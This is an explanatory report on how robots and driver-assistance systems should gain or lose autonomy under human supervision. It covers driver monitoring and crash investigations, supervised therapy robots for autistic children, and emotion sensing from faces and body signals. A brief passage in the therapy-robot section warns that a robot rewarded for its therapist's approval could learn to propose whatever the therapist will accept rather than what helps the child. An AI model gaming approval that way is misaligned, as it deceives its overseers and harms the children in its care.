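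These criteria would have addressed the weaknesses in both Fords, but it's less certain that they would have prevented the San Antonio crash. That driver received an alert 8 seconds before impact, after looking away for either 5 or 8 seconds. If it was 5, and he had watched the road for two seconds just before looking away, the new count would have included those 5 seconds, the 4 seconds of glances at the end, and anything in between. It could have been only 9 seconds when he hit the Honda, too low to trigger the warning for repeated glances. The three-second limit would still have alerted him to his longer glances sooner.

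In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also rates monitoring systems. Its tests include holding a phone-shaped object and attaching a weight to the steering wheel to imitate a hand.

Laws can require good monitoring, which ratings can only reward. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles since July 2026, whether the person or the car is steering. Under UN Regulation 171, which specifically covers driver-assistance systems, drivers remain responsible for control and must monitor their surroundings and the system at all times. The regulation took effect on 22 September 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

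The UN rules are changing to let cars do more. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) reports that a UN working party endorsed amendments in January under which a car could overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel on motorways but not elsewhere. ETSC, a European road safety group, considers this risky. Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring but had reservations about making assisted driving too similar to automated driving, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. Another proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) in April, would let cars stop prompting drivers to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

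These changes relax the requirement to hold the wheel, as Ford's hands-free mode does, but the driver still has to watch the road. They also give the driver less to do, and Endsley warned that people in that situation lose track of what a system is doing.

The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's vehicle safety regulator, to develop one. In March 2026, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and warn early enough to keep glances short. NHTSA presented early research in November 2025 but had not produced a standard when the NTSB reported.

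### The Autopilot recall

NHTSA's best-known intervention over driver attention began in August 2021 with an investigation into eleven incidents involving Teslas using Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. The investigation ended in a recall. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, filed in December 2023, Tesla acknowledged that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis.

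The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and the remedy was a software update. Depending on the car's hardware, Tesla made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks when drivers turned it on, used it away from highways or approached traffic controls such as signals. The update also began suspending Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

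By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't measure whether their drivers pay more attention.

NHTSA doubted whether the remedy was adequate and opened an inquiry in April 2024. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and the agency's own preliminary tests of updated cars. The earlier investigation had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part.

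One of NHTSA's concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it. The drivers who most need monitoring may be the least likely to leave it on. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla had made other, apparently related updates outside the recall. As of December 2026, the agency does not appear to have announced a conclusion.

### Does monitoring keep drivers attentive?

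The best evidence about ordinary driving comes from naturalistic studies, which record people driving on real roads. The NTSB cites work by Reagan and co-authors in which drivers handled phones and in-car devices more under partial automation than when driving manually. Gaspar and Carney found longer glances away from the road, as did Morando and co-authors.

These studies show that drivers are less attentive when they use partial automation, but they don't show how much driver monitoring helps. To measure that, researchers would need to compare stricter and looser monitoring on the same system, and record how well drivers handle hazards as well as how often they look at the road. Drivers might learn to look up just long enough to stop the warnings, which would increase the number of glances without improving takeovers.

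The San Antonio driver's glances had that effect, although nobody knows whether he intended it. Some drivers also misuse these systems deliberately. In an earlier fatal crash in Mountain View, California, a Tesla driver was playing a game on his phone. At that time, several manufacturers used only steering-wheel torque to judge whether drivers were engaged, and the NTSB had already asked them to find a better method.

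Driver-monitoring cameras have not ended inattentive driving. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) cites an NBC News report that found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the camera or drivers use sunglasses or hats to interfere with it. The videos suggest that some people can sleep without the car stopping them quickly, but they don't show how common this is.

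Crash reports can't settle the question either. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of crashes and other incidents involving partial automation, about 85% of the US total. This is partly because its cars automatically send the company crash data. Ford's data programs weren't set up to identify reportable crashes, and the company learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum. A manufacturer with few reports may therefore have safer cars, or it may know less about its crashes.

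### Texting when the traffic allows it

In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, went beyond allowing hands-free driving and said that drivers could sometimes text while using version 14.2.1 of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable system. Fortune (2025) quotes the start of his answer, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", and reports that safety experts consider texting while using the system illegal.

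Musk had told shareholders a month earlier that the company would look at "the safety statistics" and then allow texting, according to TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows*. He gave no figures in either statement.

Even good crash statistics could be misleading if they came from drivers who were watching the road. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets 100 situations per million miles that would cause a crash if nobody intervened. An attentive driver who handles 99 of them has one crash per million miles, while a texting driver who handles only 80 has 20. The attentive driver's low crash rate is partly the driver's own work, so it isn't evidence that the texting driver can stop watching. For the texting driver to have only one crash per million miles, Tesla would have to reduce the 100 dangerous situations to five.

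Drivers need to watch the road even in light traffic. The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 a.m. Warnings can't reliably replace attention, because the car has to detect a problem before it can warn the driver. NHTSA (2026) examined crashes in which Full Self-Driving either failed to detect that its cameras' view had deteriorated or did not alert the driver in time to react. In each crash, the system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

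Tesla's official instructions remain stricter than Musk's answer. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that they still require every driver to pay attention, even the 93-year-old in one of the company's advertisements. The people who benefit most from such a system may also have the most difficulty supervising it.

### When inattention should reduce autonomy

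A robot should carry on with an inattentive supervisor only if that is safer than the alternative. For the next stretch of road, this condition is roughly

$$h\,(1-d)\,L<S$$

Here $h$ is the expected number of situations the car will mishandle, $d$ is the share of them the driver will catch, and $L$ is the average harm from one the driver misses. $S$ is the expected harm from restricting the car, for instance by slowing or stopping it.

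When the driver is attentive, $d$ is close to 1 and the car can continue. When the driver looks away, $d$ falls, and because $L$ may be several deaths, the left side can rise quickly even if the car rarely makes mistakes. Stopping on a highway is also dangerous, so $S$ is large too. It therefore makes sense to begin with a warning, which does little harm and may raise $d$ again.

The opposite rule, giving the robot more independence when the supervisor is busy, is sound if the robot would meet this condition with nobody watching. Then $d$ is zero, so $hL$ must be smaller than $S$. The inequality can hold because the robot handles its own failures safely or because its failures do little harm. A passenger in one of Waymo's driverless taxis can sleep because the car does not depend on the passenger as its backup.

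A robot can also be right to act independently when its supervisor's interventions would do more harm than good, as in Mangalindan and Srivastava's model of the shelf-picking robot. The supervisor's help was optional in that task, whereas the driver's interventions are part of a Level 2 car's safety design.

A car could reduce its autonomy by slowing to a speed at which it can handle more hazards itself, rather than returning control to a driver who may be unable to take over. The Ford in Philadelphia was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph, its collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. The car would also have been below 65 mph, the speed above which Ford's cruise control does not slow down for stationary cars.

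## How can a robot earn independence from the therapist or teacher who supervises it?

In autism therapy or school lessons, a child uses the robot and a therapist or teacher supervises it, whereas the driver of a partly automated car does both. The child's engagement, or active involvement in the exercise or game, guides what the robot does next, such as repeating an instruction or making the game easier. The adult's approvals and corrections determine how freely the robot makes those choices.

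Most therapy robots have had little freedom. In the usual arrangement, known as Wizard of Oz, an operator secretly chooses what the robot says and does. The operator is often the therapist, who then can't give the child their full attention. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018) describes this arrangement as unsustainable in the long term, but full autonomy as unrealistic and undesirable, because a robot will sometimes choose badly, and in some kinds of therapy every action must suit the child's state and the treatment's goals.

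### DREAM: the robot proposes and the therapist decides

DREAM, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2019, tried an arrangement between these two, called supervised autonomy. The DREAM Project describes a robot that could operate by itself for limited periods under a psychotherapist's supervision. With details from Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Behaviour Models*, a survey of robots that adapt to their users, the process goes like this:

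1. Therapists write a script for the exercise.
2. Sensors record the child's movements and visible signs of emotion, and software sorts these into types of behaviour that therapists have defined.
3. The robot proposes an action. It follows the script if the session is going to plan and otherwise looks for a suitable action itself.
4. The therapist accepts the proposal or replaces it with another action.
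5. The robot carries out the chosen action, learns from the therapist's decision and observes the child again.

Goodrich and colleagues call this management by consent, since the robot waits for an answer before it acts. This approach protects the child from bad proposals, but the therapist still has a lot of work because they have to answer every one. The robot also learned from all the children's data together, so it did not adapt to each child.

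### What the clinical trials found

*Efficacy and effectiveness of robot-assisted therapy for autism spectrum disorder* (David, Baxter and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials from the project. Both targeted imitation, turn-taking and joint attention (attending to the same thing as someone else). The first involved 69 children, averaging 4.4 years old, and tested 12 robot-assisted sessions in a clinic. The second involved 63 children, averaging 5.9 years old, and tested five sessions with a simpler set-up meant for schools or homes. In both trials, outcomes were equivalent to those of standard treatment. Children in the first trial were also significantly more engaged with the robot.

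Veeva's *The efficacy of robot enhanced therapy for children with autism spectrum disorders*, a copy of a DREAM trial registration, describes the standard treatment as structured activities in which a therapist reinforces the child's adaptive behaviour. The Star's *Robots are teaching autistic children social skills and it's actually working* (2026) reports that neither trial had a group that received no therapy. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the children growing older or getting used to the tests. Hedrih's *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (2025) reports a more favourable result from another trial, in which children who had therapy with robots improved more in communication and social interaction than those who had comparable therapy from a person.

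Byford notes in *Robot-assisted therapy may help kids with autism* that a human therapist supervised the robot in the DREAM trials. The trials support using such a robot, but they don't show that its partial autonomy helped. To test that, researchers would have to compare the partially autonomous robot with the same robot under remote control. The children might do equally well with both, in which case the benefit of autonomy would be less work for the therapist.

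### SPARC: silence counts as permission

In *SPARC* (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), Senft, Baxter and colleagues proposed a way to reduce that work. At first the robot cannot choose its own actions, so the teacher selects them on a tablet. The software stores each choice and the situation in which the teacher made it. It soon begins to propose actions based on what the teacher did in similar situations. The teacher can confirm a proposal, cancel it or choose something else. If the teacher does nothing, the robot carries out the proposal after a short delay.

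This is management by exception. Nobody formally raises the robot's autonomy level. The robot becomes more independent as its teacher lets more proposals through.

In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues tested SPARC with 75 children aged 8 to 10 at two English primary schools. Each child played four rounds of a touchscreen game about food webs, in which they had to keep ten animals alive by feeding them. A small humanoid robot could encourage the child, repeat the rules or move an animal near something it could eat. The software worked from 210 measurements of the situation and had 655 possible actions.

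Twenty-five children played with a passive robot that gave only the initial instructions. Another 25 played with a supervised robot, which learned from one teacher, a psychology PhD student who didn't know the study's hypotheses. The last 25 played with an autonomous robot that used what the supervised one had learned, without anyone approving its actions.

| | Passive | Supervised | Autonomous |
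|---|---|---|---|
| Different correct animal–food pairs tried | Fewest | More | More |
| Time the animals survived | Shortest | Longer | Probably longer |
| Learning gain (1 is the maximum) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 |

After just over three hours of training, the autonomous robot had nearly the same effect on the game as the supervised one. *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision* (Senft, 2018) reports an improvement of 10% to 30% over the passive robot. The autonomous robot timed each type of action much as the teacher had, for instance in how soon it congratulated a child after an animal ate, but the two differed in how often they used the actions.

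However, although the robot learned to imitate its teacher, neither of them meaningfully improved what the children learned about food webs. Children who played the game with a robot that offered no help learned about as much. Senft and colleagues also acknowledge that hand-written or even random responses might have worked as well as the learned ones.

### Do fewer corrections show that the robot has learned?

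Senft and colleagues expected the teacher to accept more proposals and reject fewer as the robot improved, but neither number changed significantly over the 25 sessions. The teacher's diary helps explain this. In the third session, she was cancelling everything to be safe. By the thirteenth, she had noticed that the "robot was often suggesting good things but I was auto-skipping them". With practice, the work became easy enough that she could type notes on a laptop during sessions, but she never fully trusted the robot. Senft and colleagues mainly blame the excessive frequency of the robot's proposals, which sometimes left her too little time to judge them.

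The robot became good enough to run by itself, though its teacher corrected it no less often. The study's design had already set when it would work alone, so it didn't earn that independence by gaining the teacher's trust.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Let $q$ be the share of proposals that are bad, $d$ the share of bad proposals that the supervisor cancels, and $f$ the share of good ones that they cancel. Then

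$$\text{share of proposals cancelled}=q\,d+(1-q)\,f$$

The table uses invented numbers to show how the same rate of cancellation can arise in different ways.

| Situation | $q$ | $d$ | $f$ | Cancelled | Bad proposals carried out, as a share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New robot, careful supervisor | 40% | 80% | 0% | 32% | 8% |
| Improved robot, careful supervisor | 10% | 80% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
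| Unimproved robot, supervisor rarely checks | 40% | 20% | 0% | 8% | 32% |
| Improved robot, supervisor skips by habit | 10% | 80% | 27% | 32% | 2% |

Cancellations fall from 32% to 8% in both the second and third rows. In one case the robot has improved, but in the other the child experiences four times as many bad actions as at the start. A robot that gained autonomy whenever cancellations fell would gain it in both cases.

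The third row describes a realistic risk in therapy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people tend to miss the failures of a machine that performs consistently when they have other work to do, and a therapist always has a child to attend to. SPARC makes the problem worse by treating the supervisor's silence as acceptance. If the software also learns from the actions the supervisor let through, it will copy mistakes that nobody noticed. Stolarz and colleagues list how to make robots that learn this way resistant to supervisors' mistakes as an unsolved problem.

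A better test is to measure $q$ and $d$ separately. To estimate $q$, a second therapist could judge a random sample of proposals from recordings, without knowing which ones the supervisor cancelled. To estimate $d$, the software could occasionally display a proposal that everyone agrees is wrong and record whether the supervisor cancels it. The software would block the action even if the supervisor didn't, so the test would never affect the child. It would still work if the supervisor knew about such tests.

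These measurements would also show how much a long run without corrections is worth. If a supervisor catches every bad proposal and has let $n$ in a row go ahead, one can be 95% confident that the robot's rate of bad proposals is below about $3/n$. After 300 proposals, that is 1%. If the supervisor catches only a share $d$, the limit is about $3/(nd)$, so with $d$ at 20% the same 300 proposals show only that the rate is below 5%. (This assumes that one proposal's quality doesn't depend on another's and that the next child is much like the earlier ones.)

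The most direct evidence comes from letting the robot work alone and measuring what happens to the children, as Senft and colleagues did. The teacher and an experimenter stayed in the room, out of the children's sight, which would be a sensible precaution in therapy too.

### Estimating a child's engagement

A robot can also learn from the child, which Stolarz and colleagues call learning from feedback. The robot tries different actions and treats the child's response, such as greater engagement, as a reward. This makes it less dependent on the supervisor's judgement, but it has to experiment on the child and recognize whether the child is engaged.

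In *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*, Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018) used recordings of 35 autistic children, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia, to train a neural network to estimate engagement. Cameras, microphones and a wristband collected data during each child's single 25-minute therapy session with a robot. Five experts watched the recordings and rated engagement from −1 to +1. The researchers first trained a general model for all the children, then adapted copies of it to each country, then to boys and girls, and finally to each child. For 31 of the 35 children, the personalized model estimated engagement significantly better than the general one.

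However, the researchers split each child's data at random into training and test sets, so the network could learn from moments throughout the session and then estimate engagement at other moments in the same session. In practice, a robot has to use earlier data to estimate engagement later on, when the child may behave differently.

*Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children* (Jain, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which seven autistic children aged 3 to 7 played maths games with a robot at home for a month. The researchers trained models to classify whether the child was engaged at each moment in about 21 hours of recordings.

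| Data used for training | Share of disengaged moments detected |
|---|---|
| Random samples from all the children | 82% |
| Other children only | 61% |
| The early part of the same child's data | 45% |

The accuracy of about 90% reported for these models is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen engaged moment higher than a randomly chosen disengaged one. A model can do well on this measure and still miss half of the disengaged moments, because the measure doesn't depend on the cutoff score used to separate engaged from disengaged.

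A child's own early data was less useful for detecting disengagement than data from other children. This is probably because the children were most engaged at the beginning, so their early data contained few examples of disengagement to learn from. One child was engaged 82% of the time in the first tenth of the recordings and 19% in the last tenth.

Jain and colleagues also worked out when a robot could try to regain a child's attention. A quarter of the spells of disengagement lasted longer than 9.5 seconds, and these made up three quarters of the total time disengaged. If the robot had stepped in whenever the estimated probability of engagement averaged below 0.35 for three seconds, it would have responded to 73% of these long spells but also interrupted 15% of the spells in which the child was engaged.

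Engaged and disengaged spells alternate, so there are about equally many of each. For every 100 of each, the robot would respond to about 18 of the 25 disengaged spells that are long, and would needlessly interrupt 15 engaged spells. Those interruptions may be acceptable if the robot only says something encouraging, but not if it stops the exercise. The researchers calculated these figures afterwards from the recordings, and no robot used the rule with a child.

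### Why a model fitted to one child can fail on another

Children show engagement in different ways. In Rudovic and colleagues' network, body movement measurements raised the engagement estimate in one country and lowered it in the other. Differences between individuals can make engagement just as hard to estimate, since one child may fidget when bored and another when excited.

The surroundings also differ. In Jain and colleagues' study, caregivers sometimes turned the camera towards the floor, and siblings and television noise interfered with the recordings. Data from two sessions with the same child could have little in common, so even a model trained for that child may fail on another day.

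Personalizing the network doesn't always help, because it leaves less data to train each part. Only two of the Japanese children were girls, and the personalized network did worse than the general one for those two girls because it fitted their limited data too closely. Each new child also needs a new individual part, which has to be trained on data that somebody has rated.

A possible compromise is to fit models to groups of similar people, as Williams and colleagues did for trust. Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Personalised Robot Behaviour Modelling for Robot-Assisted Therapy* with 20 adults without autism, who had to memorize sequences of emotion words that a robot read out. They trained their engagement detector on people acting engaged or disengaged, and it classified the acting correctly about 85% of the time. Real behaviour was harder to interpret. Some participants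 preferred to listen with their eyes closed, which distorted the engagement estimates.

The software divided the adults into groups of 11 and 9 with similar success at the game but very different engagement. For each group, the researchers built a model of how engagement and performance responded to the difficulty of the sequences and the robot's feedback. The robot then practised on these simulated people. It needed about 10,000 sequences to learn what to do, or 1,000 sessions of ten, far more than any child could sit through. Starting with the behaviour learned for the more engaged group helped the robot with the less engaged one. When it started with the behaviour learned for the less engaged group instead, it didn't improve at all with further practice on the more engaged one.

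### When the raters disagree

All these models learn from people's judgements of engagement, which are uncertain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the five experts in Rudovic and colleagues' study had an average agreement of 0.61 on engagement. They agreed less about how pleasant the child's emotions were (0.53) and how intense they were (0.52).

Suppose that each expert's rating is the child's true engagement plus an independent error. Even a perfect estimate of engagement would then have a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.61}\approx0.78$ with one expert's ratings. Rudovic and colleagues averaged the five ratings, which cancels some of the errors and raises the reliability to

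$$\frac{5\times0.61}{1+4\times0.61}\approx0.89$$

The highest correlation to expect is then about 0.94. This helps explain why the network's average agreement with the combined ratings, 59%, was higher than the experts' agreement with each other, 55.3%. Combined ratings are steadier than a single expert's, so the comparison doesn't show that the network judges children better than people do, as Rudovic and colleagues point out.

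Averaging can't remove an error that all the raters share. If all five take closed eyes as a sign of boredom, the network will learn to do the same and will score higher for doing so.

Jain and colleagues' raters reached 0.84 on a different measure of agreement, no doubt partly because they only had to decide whether a child was engaged. But a yes-or-no rating doesn't distinguish a child who is half listening from one who has left the room.

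### Engagement with the robot is not the goal

A robot that measures engagement perfectly could still make poor decisions if it is rewarded for engagement alone. Stolarz and colleagues rewarded their simulated robot for engagement alone, for game results alone and for both. The simulated players' game results were worst when the robot was rewarded for engagement alone.

Therapy also aims for children to use what they practise when they are with other people. Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, found that children turned more towards people after the researchers withdrew the robot. Children who kept the robot mostly stayed engaged with it, and less of what they did with it carried over to everyday life. The smiles and eye contact that counted as engagement in the first DREAM trial are therefore encouraging only if children also direct them at people. If a robot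 earned independence by keeping children engaged, it could earn it by engaging a child who would do better without it.

This makes the therapist responsible for deciding when the child should stop using the robot, a decision the robot can't take over by learning to predict approvals.

### Robots in use and on trial in 2025 and 2026

Robots in schools and clinics still have limited independence. *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy*, a review of a related field, found that most robots run prepared routines, which sensors or a therapist adjust. The more autonomous ones remain at the pilot stage.

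Some special schools and rehabilitation centres in China's Fujian province use a humanoid robot that leads children through movements while a headset records their brain activity to estimate attention. 中国新闻网's *人工智能赋能孤独症辅助筛查与康复训练 “星星的孩子”康复或有新途径* (2026) quotes a teacher who values the robot's help with repetitive exercises but insists it is only an assistant. A mother says her son took part more readily and later spoke in full sentences somewhat more often. Her account can't show whether the robot caused these changes, and he already liked electronic devices.

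Newer robots can also improvise. *Building Intelligent Robots for Social Regulation Therapy* (Ramnauth, 2025) describes the first use of foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models, to deliver unscripted therapy. *Towards emotion co-regulation* presents a supervised robot that uses a language model to help parents and neurodivergent children manage emotions together. Improvised speech is harder to supervise than a script because the therapist has to judge each new sentence during a live conversation, and one suitable sentence is weak evidence that the next will be suitable.

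A Spanish robot that began its first tests in Madrid in June makes decisions and expresses emotions autonomously. According to Agencia SINC's *Crean un robot con inteligencia emocional para terapias de niños con autismo*, it predicts how both the child and the therapist might react to its actions. These predictions could help it make fewer bad proposals to the therapist. But if designers rewarded such a robot whenever the therapist approved a proposal, it could learn to propose whatever the therapist was likely to accept, whether or not it helped the child.

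Supervision is easier when the therapist can see what the robot has concluded about the child. In *Understanding Emotions in Children with Developmental Disabilities during Robot Therapy Using EDA*, the robot's eye lights showed which emotion it had recognized. A therapist who thought the robot was wrong could take control with a numeric keypad.

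## Can a robot read a person's emotions well enough to act on them?

A robot that adjusts its own autonomy whenever its supervisor seems upset has to detect a signal such as a faster heartbeat, infer an emotion from it, and decide how its autonomy should change in response. It can detect the signal correctly and still get the other two steps wrong. Often nobody is checking its conclusion, whereas a therapist who can see what a robot has concluded about a child's feelings can overrule it.

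### One racing heart, several possible causes

Suppose an orchard supervisor's wristband records a faster pulse and sweatier skin while the robot's arm reaches past a branch, and the software correctly labels this as stress. That label isn't enough for the robot to choose a response, because the right response depends on what caused the stress.

| Cause of the stress | Useful response | Change in autonomy |
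|---|---|---|
| The arm swung too close to the supervisor | Stop, back away and move more slowly | Less |
| The supervisor has fallen behind with their own picking | Do the easy jobs alone and save questions for later | More, if the robot does those jobs well |
| The supervisor has just had a bad phone call | Carry on | None |

A robot that treated all stress as fear of itself would slow down and ask more questions of someone who was already behind. That would probably raise their stress, which would make the robot slow down further.

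The timing of a change in stress signals can help to identify its cause. In *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (Gupta, Shin and colleagues, 2024), 17 people sat in an apartment while one or two robot dogs walked around it. A thin chest sensor recorded their heartbeat and a wristwatch recorded skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Both signals shifted towards stress when the robots were present and returned to normal afterwards.

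The "normal" recordings came from people watching a relaxing nature video, so the video may explain part of that difference. Comparisons between robot trials avoid this problem. People showed more stress with two robots than with one, and more when the robots were travelling through the apartment than when they were searching it. A robot at work could make a similar comparison by pausing briefly to see whether the signal falls, but it would have to interpret the result carefully because a pause also gives an overloaded supervisor one less thing to watch.

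### What each channel can miss

| Channel | What it may indicate | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Emotion, confusion, concentration | A frown of concentration looks like anger |
| Voice | Agitation, from pitch, loudness and pace | Machinery noise, a cold, or shouting across a field |
| Posture | How intense an emotion is | The person is bending or reaching for their work |
| Heart rate | Stress | Climbing a ladder also raises it |
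| Skin conductance | Agitation or mental load | Heat, movement or a loose sensor |
| Words | Feelings that the person mentions | Silence, sarcasm or a bad transcript |

In *Sense4HRI*, Scheibl, Leichert and colleagues (2026) present software for connecting such sensors to robots and stress that no sensor corresponds to a single mental state. Their survey of earlier work lists pupil size as an indicator of workload, emotional arousal and trust. A supervisor's widening pupils could therefore indicate a change in any of the three, and each might call for a different change in the robot's autonomy.

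The usual way to make emotion readings more reliable is to combine several signals. This works best when the signals fail for different reasons, but bodily signals often fail together. Someone who carries a full crate uphill has a faster pulse, heavier breathing and sweatier skin, so all three signals look like stress when the person is only exerting themselves.

Scheibl and colleagues' demonstration combines a camera with heart sensors. It sorts people first by facial expression and then by heart rate, and labels them calm, alert or stressed. They meant it to illustrate the software, and they don't report how often the labels are right. The demonstration also assumes that the face in view belongs to the person wearing the sensors, so in a busy workplace the robot could combine one worker's facial expression with another's heart rate.

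Posture seems better suited to judging the strength of an emotion than its type. *Estimating Emotional Intensity from Body Poses for Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Mou and colleagues, 2019) trained a neural network on recordings of people telling stories expressively. The network received the emotion the storyteller was supposed to convey as an input and estimated its intensity from the movement of the storyteller's joints. Its estimates correlated with the intensity scores at 0.81, compared with 0.46 for an older method.

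But those scores measured how well observers' labels matched the intended emotion, not how strongly anybody felt. They relied on the assumption that a more intense emotion is easier to recognize. The researchers had also turned 1,447 recordings into about 12,000 by mirroring each one and sampling it four times. If near-copies of a recording ended up in both the training and the test data, the 0.81 is too high.

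Sun and colleagues then had 14 people act out joy, sadness and surprise for a robot. They rated the robot's ability to perceive emotion at 4.9 out of 7 on average when it responded to its estimates of their emotions, and 3.6 when it only made noises such as "hmm" at random. This shows that people can deliberately convey an emotion to the robot, but a supervisor at work isn't acting and may be trying to hide their irritation.

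Effort and noise also make emotions harder to read from a voice, although researchers have used vocal stress to guide a robot in a space exploration experiment.

### Stopping when the person becomes anxious

Rani, Sarkar and Smith, at Vanderbilt University, built one of the first robots that acted on such signals. Sensors on a person's body provided an estimate of the person's anxiety while the robot explored. If the estimate rose above a threshold, the robot interrupted its exploration to respond to the person.

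A fixed threshold on a raw signal wouldn't work for everybody, because one person's pulse at rest can be as fast as another's under pressure. Space Daily reports that Smith had expected to explain to Sarkar why the idea would never work, but changed his mind partly because Sarkar already understood that emotion detection had to rely on each person's own patterns.

Even a threshold fitted to one person can cause many needless interruptions, because people are calm most of the time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a supervisor is anxious for 5 minutes out of every 100. The detector raises an alarm in 80% of the anxious minutes and 10% of the calm ones. Then

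$$\frac{0.8\times5}{0.8\times5+0.1\times95}=\frac{4}{13.5}\approx30\%$$

of the alarms occur when the person is anxious. If the robot is the cause of half that anxiety, only 15% of the alarms give it a reason to change what it is doing.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real anxiety. The right threshold depends on how harmful it is to interrupt the robot. A robot arm moving near someone's head can reasonably stop for a signal that is wrong most of the time, as long as stopping is safe. But the operator of a robot searching a collapsed building probably has a fast heartbeat throughout the search, so the robot shouldn't abandon a survivor because of it.

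In *Operator Engagement Detection and Robot Behavior Adaptation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2005), Rani and Sarkar turned from anxiety to the operator's engagement in the task. They reported that they could detect engagement from bodily signals in real time, and demonstrated a remotely operated robot that changed its behaviour in response.

*OpenZilo* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Rani and Sarkar's demonstration of the robot adapting to engagement as "open-loop". The demonstration replayed previously recorded signals at their original speed, so the robot's actions could not affect the person who had produced them.

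The replay can show that the robot changes its behaviour when the estimate changes, but not that the change brings a bored operator back to the task or that the system settles down. Only a test with a live operator could reveal, for example, that the robot slows down when the operator seems strained, bores them by going slowly, then speeds up and strains them again.

### Does a scowl mean anger?

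Much commercial emotion recognition relies on the face, where the science is in dispute. The traditional view is that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic expression. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence and accepted that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. They nevertheless concluded that this connection is too loose to diagnose what someone is feeling, for three reasons:

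- **Limited reliability.** People express the same emotion in different ways. An angry supervisor may scowl, smile or keep a straight face.
- **Lack of specificity.** The same movement accompanies different states. A supervisor may scowl because they are confused or concentrating on a difficult branch.
- **Limited generalizability.** Researchers haven't documented well enough how context and culture change expressions, so a rule that works in one setting may fail in another.

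Two later studies fit this account. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that people in northern Tanzania perceived emotions in faces in a universal pattern.

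Other researchers have found more regularity in facial expressions. Cowen and co-authors applied machine learning to people's behaviour in everyday settings and found that sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide (abstract reproduced in Bownds, 2020). *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions, from North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

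The sharpest disagreement is over a single set of results. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies that had measured both people's emotions and their facial movements. The average co-occurrence was only 0.13 for complete versions of the predicted expressions, and they concluded that there was no meaningful association. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) argued from the same analyses that the association was as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. It also argued that the original review had left out studies that would have made the association larger.

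Both readings can fit the numbers. The average effect in social psychology is a correlation of roughly 0.21, and 1.5 times that is about 0.32, which is substantial evidence that faces and feelings are connected. But suppose a supervisor is angry half the time and scowls half the time, with that correlation between the two. A robot that guessed "angry" at every scowl and "not angry" otherwise would be right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Scowls would therefore be a poor basis for deciding when to stop a machine, even though the correlation is useful for a theory of emotion.

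Defenders of basic emotion theory have also moved somewhat away from its simplest version. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also consider voice, gaze, touch and movement. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* (Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori, 2023) similarly calls for research on how whole bodies move in context. This supports richer sensing more than it supports a robot with a single camera pointed at its supervisor's face.

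### Spontaneous emotion and unfamiliar people

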